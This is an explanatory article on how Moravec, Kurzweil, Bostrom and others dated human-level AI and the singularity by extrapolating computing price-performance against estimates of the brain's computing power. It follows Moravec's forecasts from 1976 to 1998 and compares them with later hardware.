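# Forecasts of the singularity from computing trends, from Moravec's robot successors to Kurzweil's 2045

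## How a date for machine intelligence is drawn from hardware trends

Since the 1970s, a few researchers and inventors have tried to predict when machines will be as intelligent as people by studying the price of computers. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, plot how much computing a fixed sum of money has bought each year, and extend the curve to find the year when it reaches the brain's level. This method is hardware extrapolation. Its two best-known practitioners are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. Moravec used it to predict humanlike robots. Kurzweil used it to predict human-level AI (a machine able to do the intellectual work people do) in 2029 and a "singularity", a break in the continuity of human history, in 2045.

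*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) is an early example of the whole method. Moravec estimated that matching a human nervous system would take about a million of the computers then used in AI laboratories. A roughly comparable small machine cost about $1,000, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them, a thousandth of the number needed. The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected cheap microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall over the next five years, and then the usual tenfold fall over the following five. With this combined thousandfold fall, a million dollars would buy human equivalence in about ten years, by the mid-1980s.

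That date depends on four inputs, and all the later dates depend on some version of them: an estimate of the brain's computing power, a trend in the price of computing, a price at which the machine counts as available, and an assumption about when the software will be ready.

A brain estimate is the number of operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina, whose job robot vision programs could already do, and arrived at 10¹⁴. Neuroscientists have not settled on a figure. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match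 the Human Brain?* (2020) and judged that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ is plausibly enough. A program that works quite differently from the brain might do the same tasks with less.

A forecast has to specify a price because supercomputers are always years ahead of desktop machines. In 1998 the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate for the brain, but he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. His earlier forecasts used other prices, such as $10,000 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), his one-page history of his forecasts. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead estimated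 when the world's best supercomputer would match the brain, then allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such a machine. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, has compared hardware costs with wages. Hardware that runs for three years could cost $2.6 million upfront and still cost no more per hour than a person earning $100 an hour.

Nobody had a comparable curve for software. Moravec argued that programs improve as fast as researchers get better machines, and that AI had made little progress for thirty years because its computers had been stuck at about a million instructions per second. But he recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Bostrom made what he called "a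 wild guess" that neuroscience would supply the necessary principles in about fifteen years. Kurzweil also looked to brain research. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the software would take so many false starts that self-aware machines would appear only on hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

Machine learning has since changed this part of the problem. Training a system means running it many times, so it takes far more computing than using it once. But training also turns computing and data into software that nobody would have known how to write by hand. As Carlsmith pointed out for Open Philanthropy, a forecast that includes the computing needed for training begins to quantify the difficulty of the software, which the older forecasts could not do.

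### Moore's law and price-performance

Most people know the hardware trend as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, began with a narrower point about manufacturing cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, up to the point where too many chips come out faulty. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

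Moore drew his line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of Moore's law. In 1975, by then at Intel, he lowered his projected rate to a doubling every two years. The industry organised its work around meeting the projection, which is partly why the law held for so long.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, usually measured in operations per second for $1,000 in constant (inflation-adjusted) dollars. Moore's law doesn't cover speed or cost, but as long as smaller transistors also made computers faster and cheaper, the difference hardly mattered, and people used "Moore's law" for both trends. Bostrom complained in a note that the law's exact meaning was unclear and proposed restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

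Price-performance suits the forecasters better because it includes every source of improvement, such as processor designs that raise performance without smaller transistors, and because it has a much longer history. Moravec plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, and Kurzweil plotted 49 across the twentieth century, starting with mechanical and electromechanical calculators. Kurzweil counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to sustain the trend. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over. Showing that transistors cannot shrink much further therefore does not rebut his forecast without also showing that nothing will replace them.

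### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. Kurzweil liked to explain this with the tale of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous amount on each square after that. The inventor has about 4 billion grains after 32 squares, the yield of one large field, and would have about 18 million trillion after all 64.

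Exponential growth looks flat for most of its length on an ordinary chart and then shoots up, so forecasters use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount (a thousand, on Moravec's 1998 chart). Steady doubling makes a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking. Moravec and Kurzweil both saw that bend in their data. Moravec estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. The estimate of the brain's capacity is a horizontal line near the top of the chart, and the forecast is the year in which the computing line crosses it.

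Suppose that a $1,000 computer is 1,000 times too weak to match the brain. Ten doublings multiply its speed by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which closes the gap. If price-performance doubles every year, that takes 10 years. If it doubles every two years, it takes 20. In general:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ speed of today's machine at the chosen price)

where log₂ of a ratio is the number of doublings it contains.

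Now suppose that the brain estimate was ten times too low. The computer is really 10,000 times too weak, and closing the gap takes 13.3 doublings. The tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings, which take a little over three years at one doubling a year and less than seven at one every two years. The forecasters therefore thought they could be badly wrong about the brain and still be nearly right about the date. Kurzweil wrote that changing his brain estimate by factors of ten would shift the prediction by relatively few years. Bostrom wrote that a tenfold higher figure would add three to five years.

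The arithmetic is correct, but it limits the effect of only some errors. The brain estimate is inside the formula's logarithm, while the doubling time multiplies the whole result. Someone who assumes a doubling every year, when the true figure is every two, will predict half the true wait. Errors in the brain estimate also matter more when the trend is slow. AI Impacts put the fall in hardware prices around 2017 at roughly tenfold every 10 to 16 years, against tenfold every four years over the longer term. At the slower pace, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 10 to 16 years. The choice of machine price also matters, because $1,000 and $2.6 million are more than 11 doublings apart.

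Estimates of the computing needed to match the brain may differ by much more than a factor of ten. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Katja Grace (2015) used three estimates from a workshop on brain emulation, 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second, depending on how much of the brain's biology a simulation must include. If prices fall tenfold every four years, hardware would compete with a $100-an-hour human in 12, 28 or 40 years, between 2027 and 2055. The ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain therefore produces a 28-year range of dates, which may be too wide for some uses of the forecast.

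### Units

The forecasters used different measures of computing speed. Moravec used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Kurzweil used "cps", or calculations per second. More recent work uses FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is arithmetic on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. To compare the forecasts, all three can be converted to operations per second, so Moravec's 100 million MIPS becomes 10¹⁴. The conversion is rough because a computer instruction may only move a number from one place to another, and a "calculation" in Kurzweil's brain estimate is an event in a single connection between neurons.

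The choice of unit alone can shift the forecast date. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil's projections assume a type of calculation suited to neural networks, which he estimated to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary processor calculations. He estimated that this assumption made the date about six years earlier. Specialised hardware raises the same difficulty. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed that Moravec equated with 3 million MIPS, but its general-purpose power was about 1,000 MIPS.

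A computer also needs more than speed. Even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data, and Carlsmith warned that for this reason operations per second alone can't show whether a particular computer could do the brain's work. AI Impacts has also rated the brain by communication, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a machine moves information internally. By that measure, hardware equal to a brain cost between $200 million and $7 billion in 2015. This distinction matters little when two forecasts are a factor of a thousand apart, but it matters a good deal when somebody announces that a new machine has just passed the human brain.

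### Brain parity, human-level AI and the singularity

Brain parity is the point where the lines cross on the chart, when a machine of a stated price reaches the estimate of the brain's computing power, whatever its software can do. Human-level AI depends on what the machine can do, and may arrive at a different time. In a postscript dated October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's supercomputer Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, had overtaken Moravec's brain estimate, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Kurzweil also gave the two separate dates. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2019, but did not expect to have both the hardware and the software for human intelligence until 2029.

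These authors use "singularity" in different ways. Vinge defines it by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which then drives progress too fast for people to follow, so it would come with human-level AI or soon after. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, based his 1996 version on doubling times alone. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes its opening, in which, once AIs do the research, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, with the intervals shrinking towards zero. Yudkowsky expected computers to match the brain's raw processing power in 2021.

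Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, 16 years after he expects human-level AI. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he chose the date because he expected the computing capacity produced each year by the mid-2040s to be a billion times that of all human brains. Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 therefore refer to different events. The table lists the main forecasts in order of publication.

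| Author | Year | Date given | What was to happen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1976 | About 1986 | A million dollars buys computing equal to a human brain |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2020 or 2030 | A $10,000 computer reaches 10¹³ operations per second, his brain estimate at the time |
| Vinge | 1993 | Between 2005 and 2030 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Computers match the brain's raw processing power |
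| Moravec | 1998 | Before 2030 | A home computer reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second, his revised brain estimate |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 2004–2008 | The best supercomputer reaches his lower brain estimate, 10¹⁴ operations per second |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 2015–2024 | The best supercomputer reaches his upper brain estimate, 10¹⁷ operations per second |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, his brain estimate |
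| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test, by conversing so well that judges cannot tell it from a person |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | The singularity |

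## Moravec's 1988 forecast in Mind Children

In the 1970s Moravec was a graduate student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he was trying to make a mobile robot find its way by sight. Each camera image contained a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to visit every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns and hours to match the views from two eyes, as he recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998). A person's visual system does far more in a tenth of a second. Moravec decided that the computers were far too slow, and he spent much of the next fifteen years working out by how much. The result was the forecast in *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in 1988.

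### The estimates of the 1970s

Moravec first wrote up an estimate of the brain's computing power in 1974. He counted the switching operations in a brain, compared them with the switching in computer circuits, and got roughly 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers' machines ran at about 10⁶ and had done so for twenty years. But a transistor that cost $100 in 1950 cost about a cent by 1970, and Intel was making a whole computer on a chip. He figured that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

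The 1976 paper on raw power, with its millionfold gap between computers and brains, started from vision. Moravec reasoned in four steps:

1. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as subtracting the local average to sharpen detail. He therefore credited it with a thousand operations per image.
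3. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points.
4. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, even with tightly written code. It was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million.

He then cut the gap to 100,000, because a general-purpose computer doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. That figure covers only vision, and in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) he put the visual cortex at about a tenth of the brain, which brings the estimate for the whole brain back to a million PDP-10s.

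The second step assumes that each layer of the cortex does as much computation as a layer of the retina. Physiologists had studied the first layers of the visual system in some detail but knew much less about what the deeper layers compute, so nobody could check this assumption.

Moravec also compared computers with the brain using a method that doesn't involve vision. He defined the "compute power" of a machine that can pass into any of N equally likely states in t seconds as log₂N ÷ t, in bits per second. A PDP-10 instruction combined one of 2⁵ commands, one of 2⁴ fast storage registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, or 27 bits every millionth of a second. He reduced this to about 10⁷ bits per second, mainly because many different sequences of instructions produce the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change state 1,000 times a second, and got 4 ×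 10¹³ bits per second.

The ratio is 4 million, which Moravec rounded to "about a million" and took as agreement with the vision calculation. The agreement is weaker than it looks because he removed redundancy from the computer's figure but not from the brain's, which treats every neuron as an independent switch whose every change counts. Any redundancy in the brain would lower its figure.

The 1978 essay also gives a new estimate of the cost of matching a brain. The fastest scientific computers cost $10 million each and ran at more than 100 times the speed of a PDP-10, so 10,000 of them would be enough, for $100 billion. Moravec called this "an offer easily refused". With costs falling tenfold every five years, he expected the same power to cost $10 million by the start of the 21st century. In 1976 he had priced a million small computers at a billion dollars and had counted on a one-off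 hundredfold price drop from microprocessors. Dropping those two assumptions moved his date for a machine costing a few million dollars from about 1986 to about 2000.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), published in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, Moravec still argued that a large array of microprocessors could close the gap sooner, in ten years. In the 1998 preface, he thought it implausible that anyone would have spent billions of dollars on hardware that might produce one humanlike machine.

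### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory and believed that AI lacked ideas more than hardware, answered the 1976 paper within weeks. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) begins with general doubts about Moravec's conclusions. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

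Moravec had compared AI to flight. He argued that early aircraft designers struggled because their engines were too weak, and that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Likewise, he claimed, "brute force" solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called this "simply false." Using Moravec's own numbers, he argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture with the equipment he had. Processing one picture completely would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model of the PDP-10 would need only about nine hours.

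This is a good argument against the claim that the solutions were known, and Moravec had no such demonstration. It is weaker against the same paper's claim that researchers find solutions by trying many schemes and comparing the results, because at nine hours a picture, testing one scheme on a hundred pictures would take more than a month. McCarthy partly conceded the point, allowing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power".

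Moravec and McCarthy never settled their disagreement. In a 1998 exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies now hosts, Moravec wrote that McCarthy and his fellow pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could get full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most human competence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and a vast store of accumulated knowledge.

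McCarthy nevertheless recommended *Mind Children* when Harvard University Press consulted him. In his letter, kept in a file dated December 1986 (McCarthy, 1986), he praised the number of ideas in the manuscript and predicted that the book would be popular. Most of his nine requests for changes concerned errors, missing references and repetition. He objected that several ideas for building extremely small computers involved "wishful thinking" that Moravec didn't sufficiently acknowledge. In his notes, he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He did not dispute the trend, and he did not return in the letter to whether more power would produce intelligence.

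### From the retina to the whole brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec had dropped the idea of a crash programme and wanted to make the case "more rigorously and more dispassionately", as he put it in 2004. His new calculation again began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina was the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and programmers had already written software that did a similar job for robots. Moravec could therefore estimate the computing needed to reproduce what the retina does without simulating its cells.

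The retina detects edges and motion. It sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, and it can process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). The retina's job therefore takes

1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ operations per second

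A billion operations per second was roughly the full power of a Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the 1980s. Moravec scaled this figure up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, multiplying it by about 10,000 to get 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second, or 10 teraops.

The retina is at least a real benchmark, unlike the 1974 count of switching operations, because anyone can write an edge detector and time it. The factor of 10,000 is harder to justify. It assumes that the rest of the brain computes at the retina's rate and that the number of neurons is the right measure of the rest of the brain's size.

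A commentary at Serendip Studio, a science education site, objects that the retinal task is only one of many that the nervous system performs. It assumes that the brain has a trillion neurons, each processing a million instructions a second, and arrives at a figure far above even the larger estimate that Moravec published in 1998. The objection is fair, but the calculation is flawed. A trillion times a million is 10¹⁸ instructions per second, which the commentary misstates as 10¹⁸ MIPS, a million times too many. A neuron can also produce only about a thousand pulses a second, not a million.

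Nobody knows whether the retina is typical of the brain as a whole. It has a fixed and fairly simple job, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make it compact. Moravec's method overstates the computing power needed to match the brain if retinal circuits do an unusual amount of computing per neuron, and understates it if cortical neurons do more than retinal ones, for example because each has many more connections or stores memories.

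His estimate also depends on efficient programming. It assumes programs that reproduce the combined effect of large groups of neurons, as an edge detector does for the retina. Copying the brain cell by cell would take much more computing power. Dividing 10¹³ operations per second among 100 billion neurons gives each only 100, and Moravec admitted in 1998 that even 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a neuron.

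The choice of neuron count is easier to test, because Moravec himself switched to scaling by volume in the 1990s. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and accounting for this raised his estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁴. Even neuron counts don't give a multiplier of exactly 10,000. His 1978 essay put the retina at 20 million neurons and the brain at 40 billion, or 100 billion for animals with near-human behaviour. Those figures give a multiplier of 2,000 to 5,000 and a brain estimate of 2 to 5 × 10¹², which is lower than 10¹⁴ by a factor of up to 50. With costs falling tenfold every five years, a factor of 50 shifts the predicted date by about eight and a half years, which is tolerable in a forty-year forecast.

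### The cost curve and the dates

The other half of the forecast was a chart of how much computing a given sum had bought over the years, beginning before electronic computers. *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), a later version with more machines, goes back to 1900 and uses manual calculation as its baseline. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators increased the computing a given sum could buy a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and electronic machines increased it another millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It doubled about every four years in the first period and about every two in the second.

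Starting the curve so early helped Moravec answer anyone who expected the trend to end with the integrated circuit, since older technologies had sustained it before. But growth in the early part of the curve is too slow to help much in setting a date, so the forecast depends on the faster pace of the electronic era.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. That is a ten-thousandfold drop in price over about twenty years, or tenfold every five years, the same rate he had used since 1976.

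His later summaries of the book differ slightly. In 1998 he described the forecast as humanlike performance in "ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years", and in 2004 as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The two versions are compatible, because if prices fall tenfold every five years, a machine that costs $1,000 in 2030 would cost $10,000 in 2025.

The table shows how the forecast changed from 1974 to 1988. The brain estimates for 1976 and 1978 are approximate conversions from "a million computers" at a million instructions per second each.

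| Written | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million | About 1986 |
| 1978 | 10¹² | $10 million | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | By 2030 |

The dates in the last column keep getting later, as AI forecasts are notorious for doing. Part of the delay between 1978 and 1988 comes from a more pessimistic view of the problem, since the brain estimate rose tenfold, which added five years. But the largest step, from before 2010 to 2030, comes entirely from the price of the machine. Moravec had noticed that each AI researcher was getting less computing power as shared mainframes gave way to smaller machines for groups and then to workstations for individuals, while weapons laboratories and codebreakers had the supercomputers.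 He therefore forecast when an ordinary researcher could have a sufficiently powerful machine, rather than when the first one would exist.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

*Mind Children* is now often cited as a failed forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks the practice of predicting when AI will arrive from estimates about the brain. The dialogue opens with a character named Hans Moravec, who projects "strong AI" (roughly, human-level AI) for "2010 or thereabouts". Scott Alexander repeated the date when he described the dialogue on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. Several readers checked the book and complained that it contains no such prediction.

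In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected only hardware before 2010, a $10 million supercomputer with 10 teraops. The passage comes under the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. A couple of pages later, he describes the robot that "will work alongside us in half a century", which would be 2038. Its reasoning would be far better than a person's, and its perception and movement about as good.

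People who read the book when it was new understood it the same way. In *The Souls of the New Machines* (1989), a review for *The New York Times*, the science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop reported that robots would reach humanlike abilities "within 50 years or so". Tom Easton, the book columnist of *Analog*, remembered the forecast as about 50 years in *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton, 1997). In the publisher's description of the paperback, *Mind Children The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence* (Moravec, 1990), machines equal humans "within the next fifty years".

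The 2010 reading has a better defence than anything in these passages. If 10 teraops are enough for a human mind, and a supercomputer has 10 teraops before 2010, then human-level AI ought to be possible on that supercomputer. Moravec had argued this way in the 1970s, when he wanted somebody to build one enormous machine. In his 1978 essay, he observed that technology had electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, at equal intervals that paralleled three equal stages in the evolution of brains. "By analogy," he concluded, "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010."

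But Moravec wrote that line ten years before the book, and it has nothing to do with the retina or the price of computers. By 1988 he no longer expected anybody to give AI researchers a supercomputer, so predicting a supercomputer by a certain date did not mean predicting AI by then. Critics can fairly argue that his own premises should have led him to expect AI sooner, but that doesn't show that he did.

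The meaning of "human equivalence in 40 years" is less clear. Some readers take it as a forecast of intelligent machines, others as a forecast of sufficiently powerful personal computers, with the intelligence to follow. Moravec's 1998 phrase "humanlike performance" suggests that he didn't separate the two very carefully. He believed that software would keep up with whatever hardware researchers had, so sufficiently powerful computers and intelligent machines would arrive close together. He can reasonably be read as expecting human-level machines between 2028 and 2038.

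### Robots as heirs

The title refers to robots, which Moravec thought of as humanity's children, made from human knowledge rather than genes. He had already suggested in the *Analog* article that cultural and technological evolution, which is far faster than natural selection, might completely replace DNA-based evolution. In the book he compared existing machines to newborns that need constant attention, and expected them to mature within a century into beings as complex as people, and then into something greater. He wrote that people could take pride when the machines "refer to themselves as our descendants".

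These descendants need not look human. Moravec imagined a "robot bush", a stem about a yard long with two arms that branch repeatedly, ending in about a trillion microscopic fingers. It could reach into a machine or a living body and repair it by touch, almost instantly. Humans might not be left behind, because Moravec thought a person's mind could move into a machine. He expected a future best described by "the words postbiological or even supernatural", a line Rasmus quoted in a review for the website Street Tech.

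Waldrop took the book seriously as a forecast. He admired its survey of robotics, especially the explanation of why seeing and walking are harder for machines than playing chess or proving theorems. But he argued that robots can be our heirs only if they have minds in the sense that we do, and complained that Moravec had said little more than that consciousness would be "emergent" in complex systems. Waldrop agreed that thought is a form of information processing, but he wanted Moravec to argue for it. He also thought that Moravec had failed to ask whether the future he described was desirable, and found the book "perilously close" to uncritical enthusiasm. It says little about what humanlike robots would do to employment or to people's sense of purpose, and mentions war only in passing, although the military had always been a main sponsor of robotics.

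Moravec's date does not depend on whether a robot that could do everything people do would be conscious, or on whether anybody wants one. Waldrop repeated the premise that computing would continue to improve at current rates and did not examine the estimate of 10 teraops.

The physicist Roger Penrose rejected a deeper premise, that what the brain does is computation. Every estimate of the brain's computing power, including Moravec's, depends on it. Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in *Matter Over Mind* (The New York Review of Books, 1990), a few months after publishing his own book on the subject, *The Emperor's New Mind*. He argued that human understanding, above all in mathematics, involves something that no computation can reproduce. If he were right, the brain would have no equivalent in operations per second, and no growth in computing power could match it. Few AI researchers accepted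 the argument.

### What happened to the hardware milestones

Machines reached the $10 million milestone early. By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10 teraops. In 2004, by Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh G5 computers into a cluster that passed 10 teraops on a benchmark and cost about $6 million, a record low for that speed. The cluster came about six years earlier than Moravec had forecast in 1988 and cost $4 million less, before allowing for inflation.

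Moravec was also right that roboticists would not get to use such machines. His own company, Seegrid, was then building self-navigating vehicles whose onboard computers did about a billion operations per second, which he rated at about the brainpower of a guppy. The cluster was ten thousand times faster.

The $1,000 milestone came even further ahead of the forecast, by thirteen years, if a graphics card counts. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a video game card that went on sale in March 2017 for $699, was one of the first cards under $1,000 to pass 10 teraops, with a peak of about 11. That price excludes the rest of the computer, but $1,000 in 1988 was worth about $2,000 by 2017, which leaves enough for the other parts.

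The comparison with Virginia Tech's cluster favors the card. The card's 11 teraops is a theoretical maximum on 32-bit numbers, while the cluster's figure is a measured speed on 64-bit numbers, which the card handles at about a thirtieth of its 32-bit rate. The lower precision probably doesn't matter for Moravec's purpose, because his estimate came from simple image operations, such as edge detection, that don't require 64-bit arithmetic. Graphics cards are also very good at this kind of work, which applies the same operation to millions of points at once.

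Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) found that commercially available computing power had become about seven times cheaper in four years, close to the tenfold every five years that Moravec had assumed. AI Impacts had measured a much slower fall in prices around 2017, so the rate depends on which machines and prices one chooses. The article called software "almost certainly the gating item" and included a guess that true AI was still two or three decades away.

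Moravec's nearer-term forecasts for robots did worse than his forecasts for chips. In the 1998 preface he judged that they had held up well with "one big exception", the household robot. In 1988, several small companies were making cleaning, security and transport robots that navigated by sensing walls and special markers. Moravec had hoped these would lead to robots that could see their surroundings and roam freely, but customers didn't buy the first machines, and the companies failed.

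## Moravec's 1998 revision and its timetable for robots

Ten years after *Mind Children*, Moravec revised his forecast in the paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and a second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. He now thought matching the brain would take ten times as much computing power, but computers were also improving faster. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain in the 2020s. He also predicted what robots would be able to do in each decade up to 2040, so readers can check his forecast against robots' abilities as well as the price of chips.

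### A bigger brain and faster computers

Moravec again started from the retina, whose work he equated with 10⁹ operations per second. In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons. This time Moravec used volume. A human brain takes up about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he put at 100,000 times the size of the retina, so his estimate was

10⁹ operations per second × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ operations per second

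or 100 million MIPS. The multiplier is very round. In a later article, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he described the retina's circuitry as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. That is about 0.03 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain only 50,000 times larger. But a factor of two is a single doubling, or about a year at the pace of the 1990s.

The choice of volume over neuron count matters more. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, questioned it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). He pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might be "too small", but by these figures it is too large.) He also tried counting the signals that pass between columns of neurons in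 the cortex and got 10¹⁶, at least a thousand times the result from his first method.

Moravec replied that evolution can produce one large neuron as easily as two small ones with the same energy and material, so it should maximise computing per unit of volume. He rejected counting signals because that measures the brain's activity rather than the useful result. This is a reasonable defence of using volume, but the retina may still be untypical. Moravec admitted that because the retina must be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed it unusually tightly, or may have been unable to use better designs that are available to the rest of the brain.

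He also estimated that the brain holds 10¹⁴ bytes of memory, or 100 terabytes, assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores about one byte. Computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation they could perform per second, and the brain seemed to fit the same ratio. The figure of one byte per synapse was little more than a guess, although Sandberg thought modelling experience supported it.

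Moravec estimated that personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak to do a brain's work. A million is about 20 doublings, so computers would be powerful enough in 2019 if their power doubled every year, as in the 1990s, in 2029 if it doubled every 18 months, as in the 1980s, and in 2039 if it doubled every two years, as it had before then. His forecast of the 2020s therefore depended on a speed-up that had begun less than twenty years earlier.

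Moravec knew that many engineers expected the trend to end. He recalled that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, when chip features were approaching three micrometres, and that research laboratories already had solutions. He expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over within about a decade. They didn't, but ordinary transistors kept shrinking. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025, can perform up to about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Its list price of $1,999 was worth about $1,000 in 1998 money. Even allowing for the cost of the rest of the computer, the hardware arrived in the decade Moravec had named.

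### Deep Blue as a check on the estimate

Moravec found some support for his brain estimate in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in May 1997. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10¹² operations per second to match it, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one-thirtieth efficient at chess, since chess is a strange problem for a brain. Kasparov and Deep Blue would then have had about the same effective computing power, as their close match suggested.

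Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If the brain estimate had been 10¹⁵, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. At most, the match is evidence against estimates below 3 × 10¹², because Kasparov would then have needed more than his whole brain to match Deep Blue. Even this depends on how good the software is. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while examining about 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

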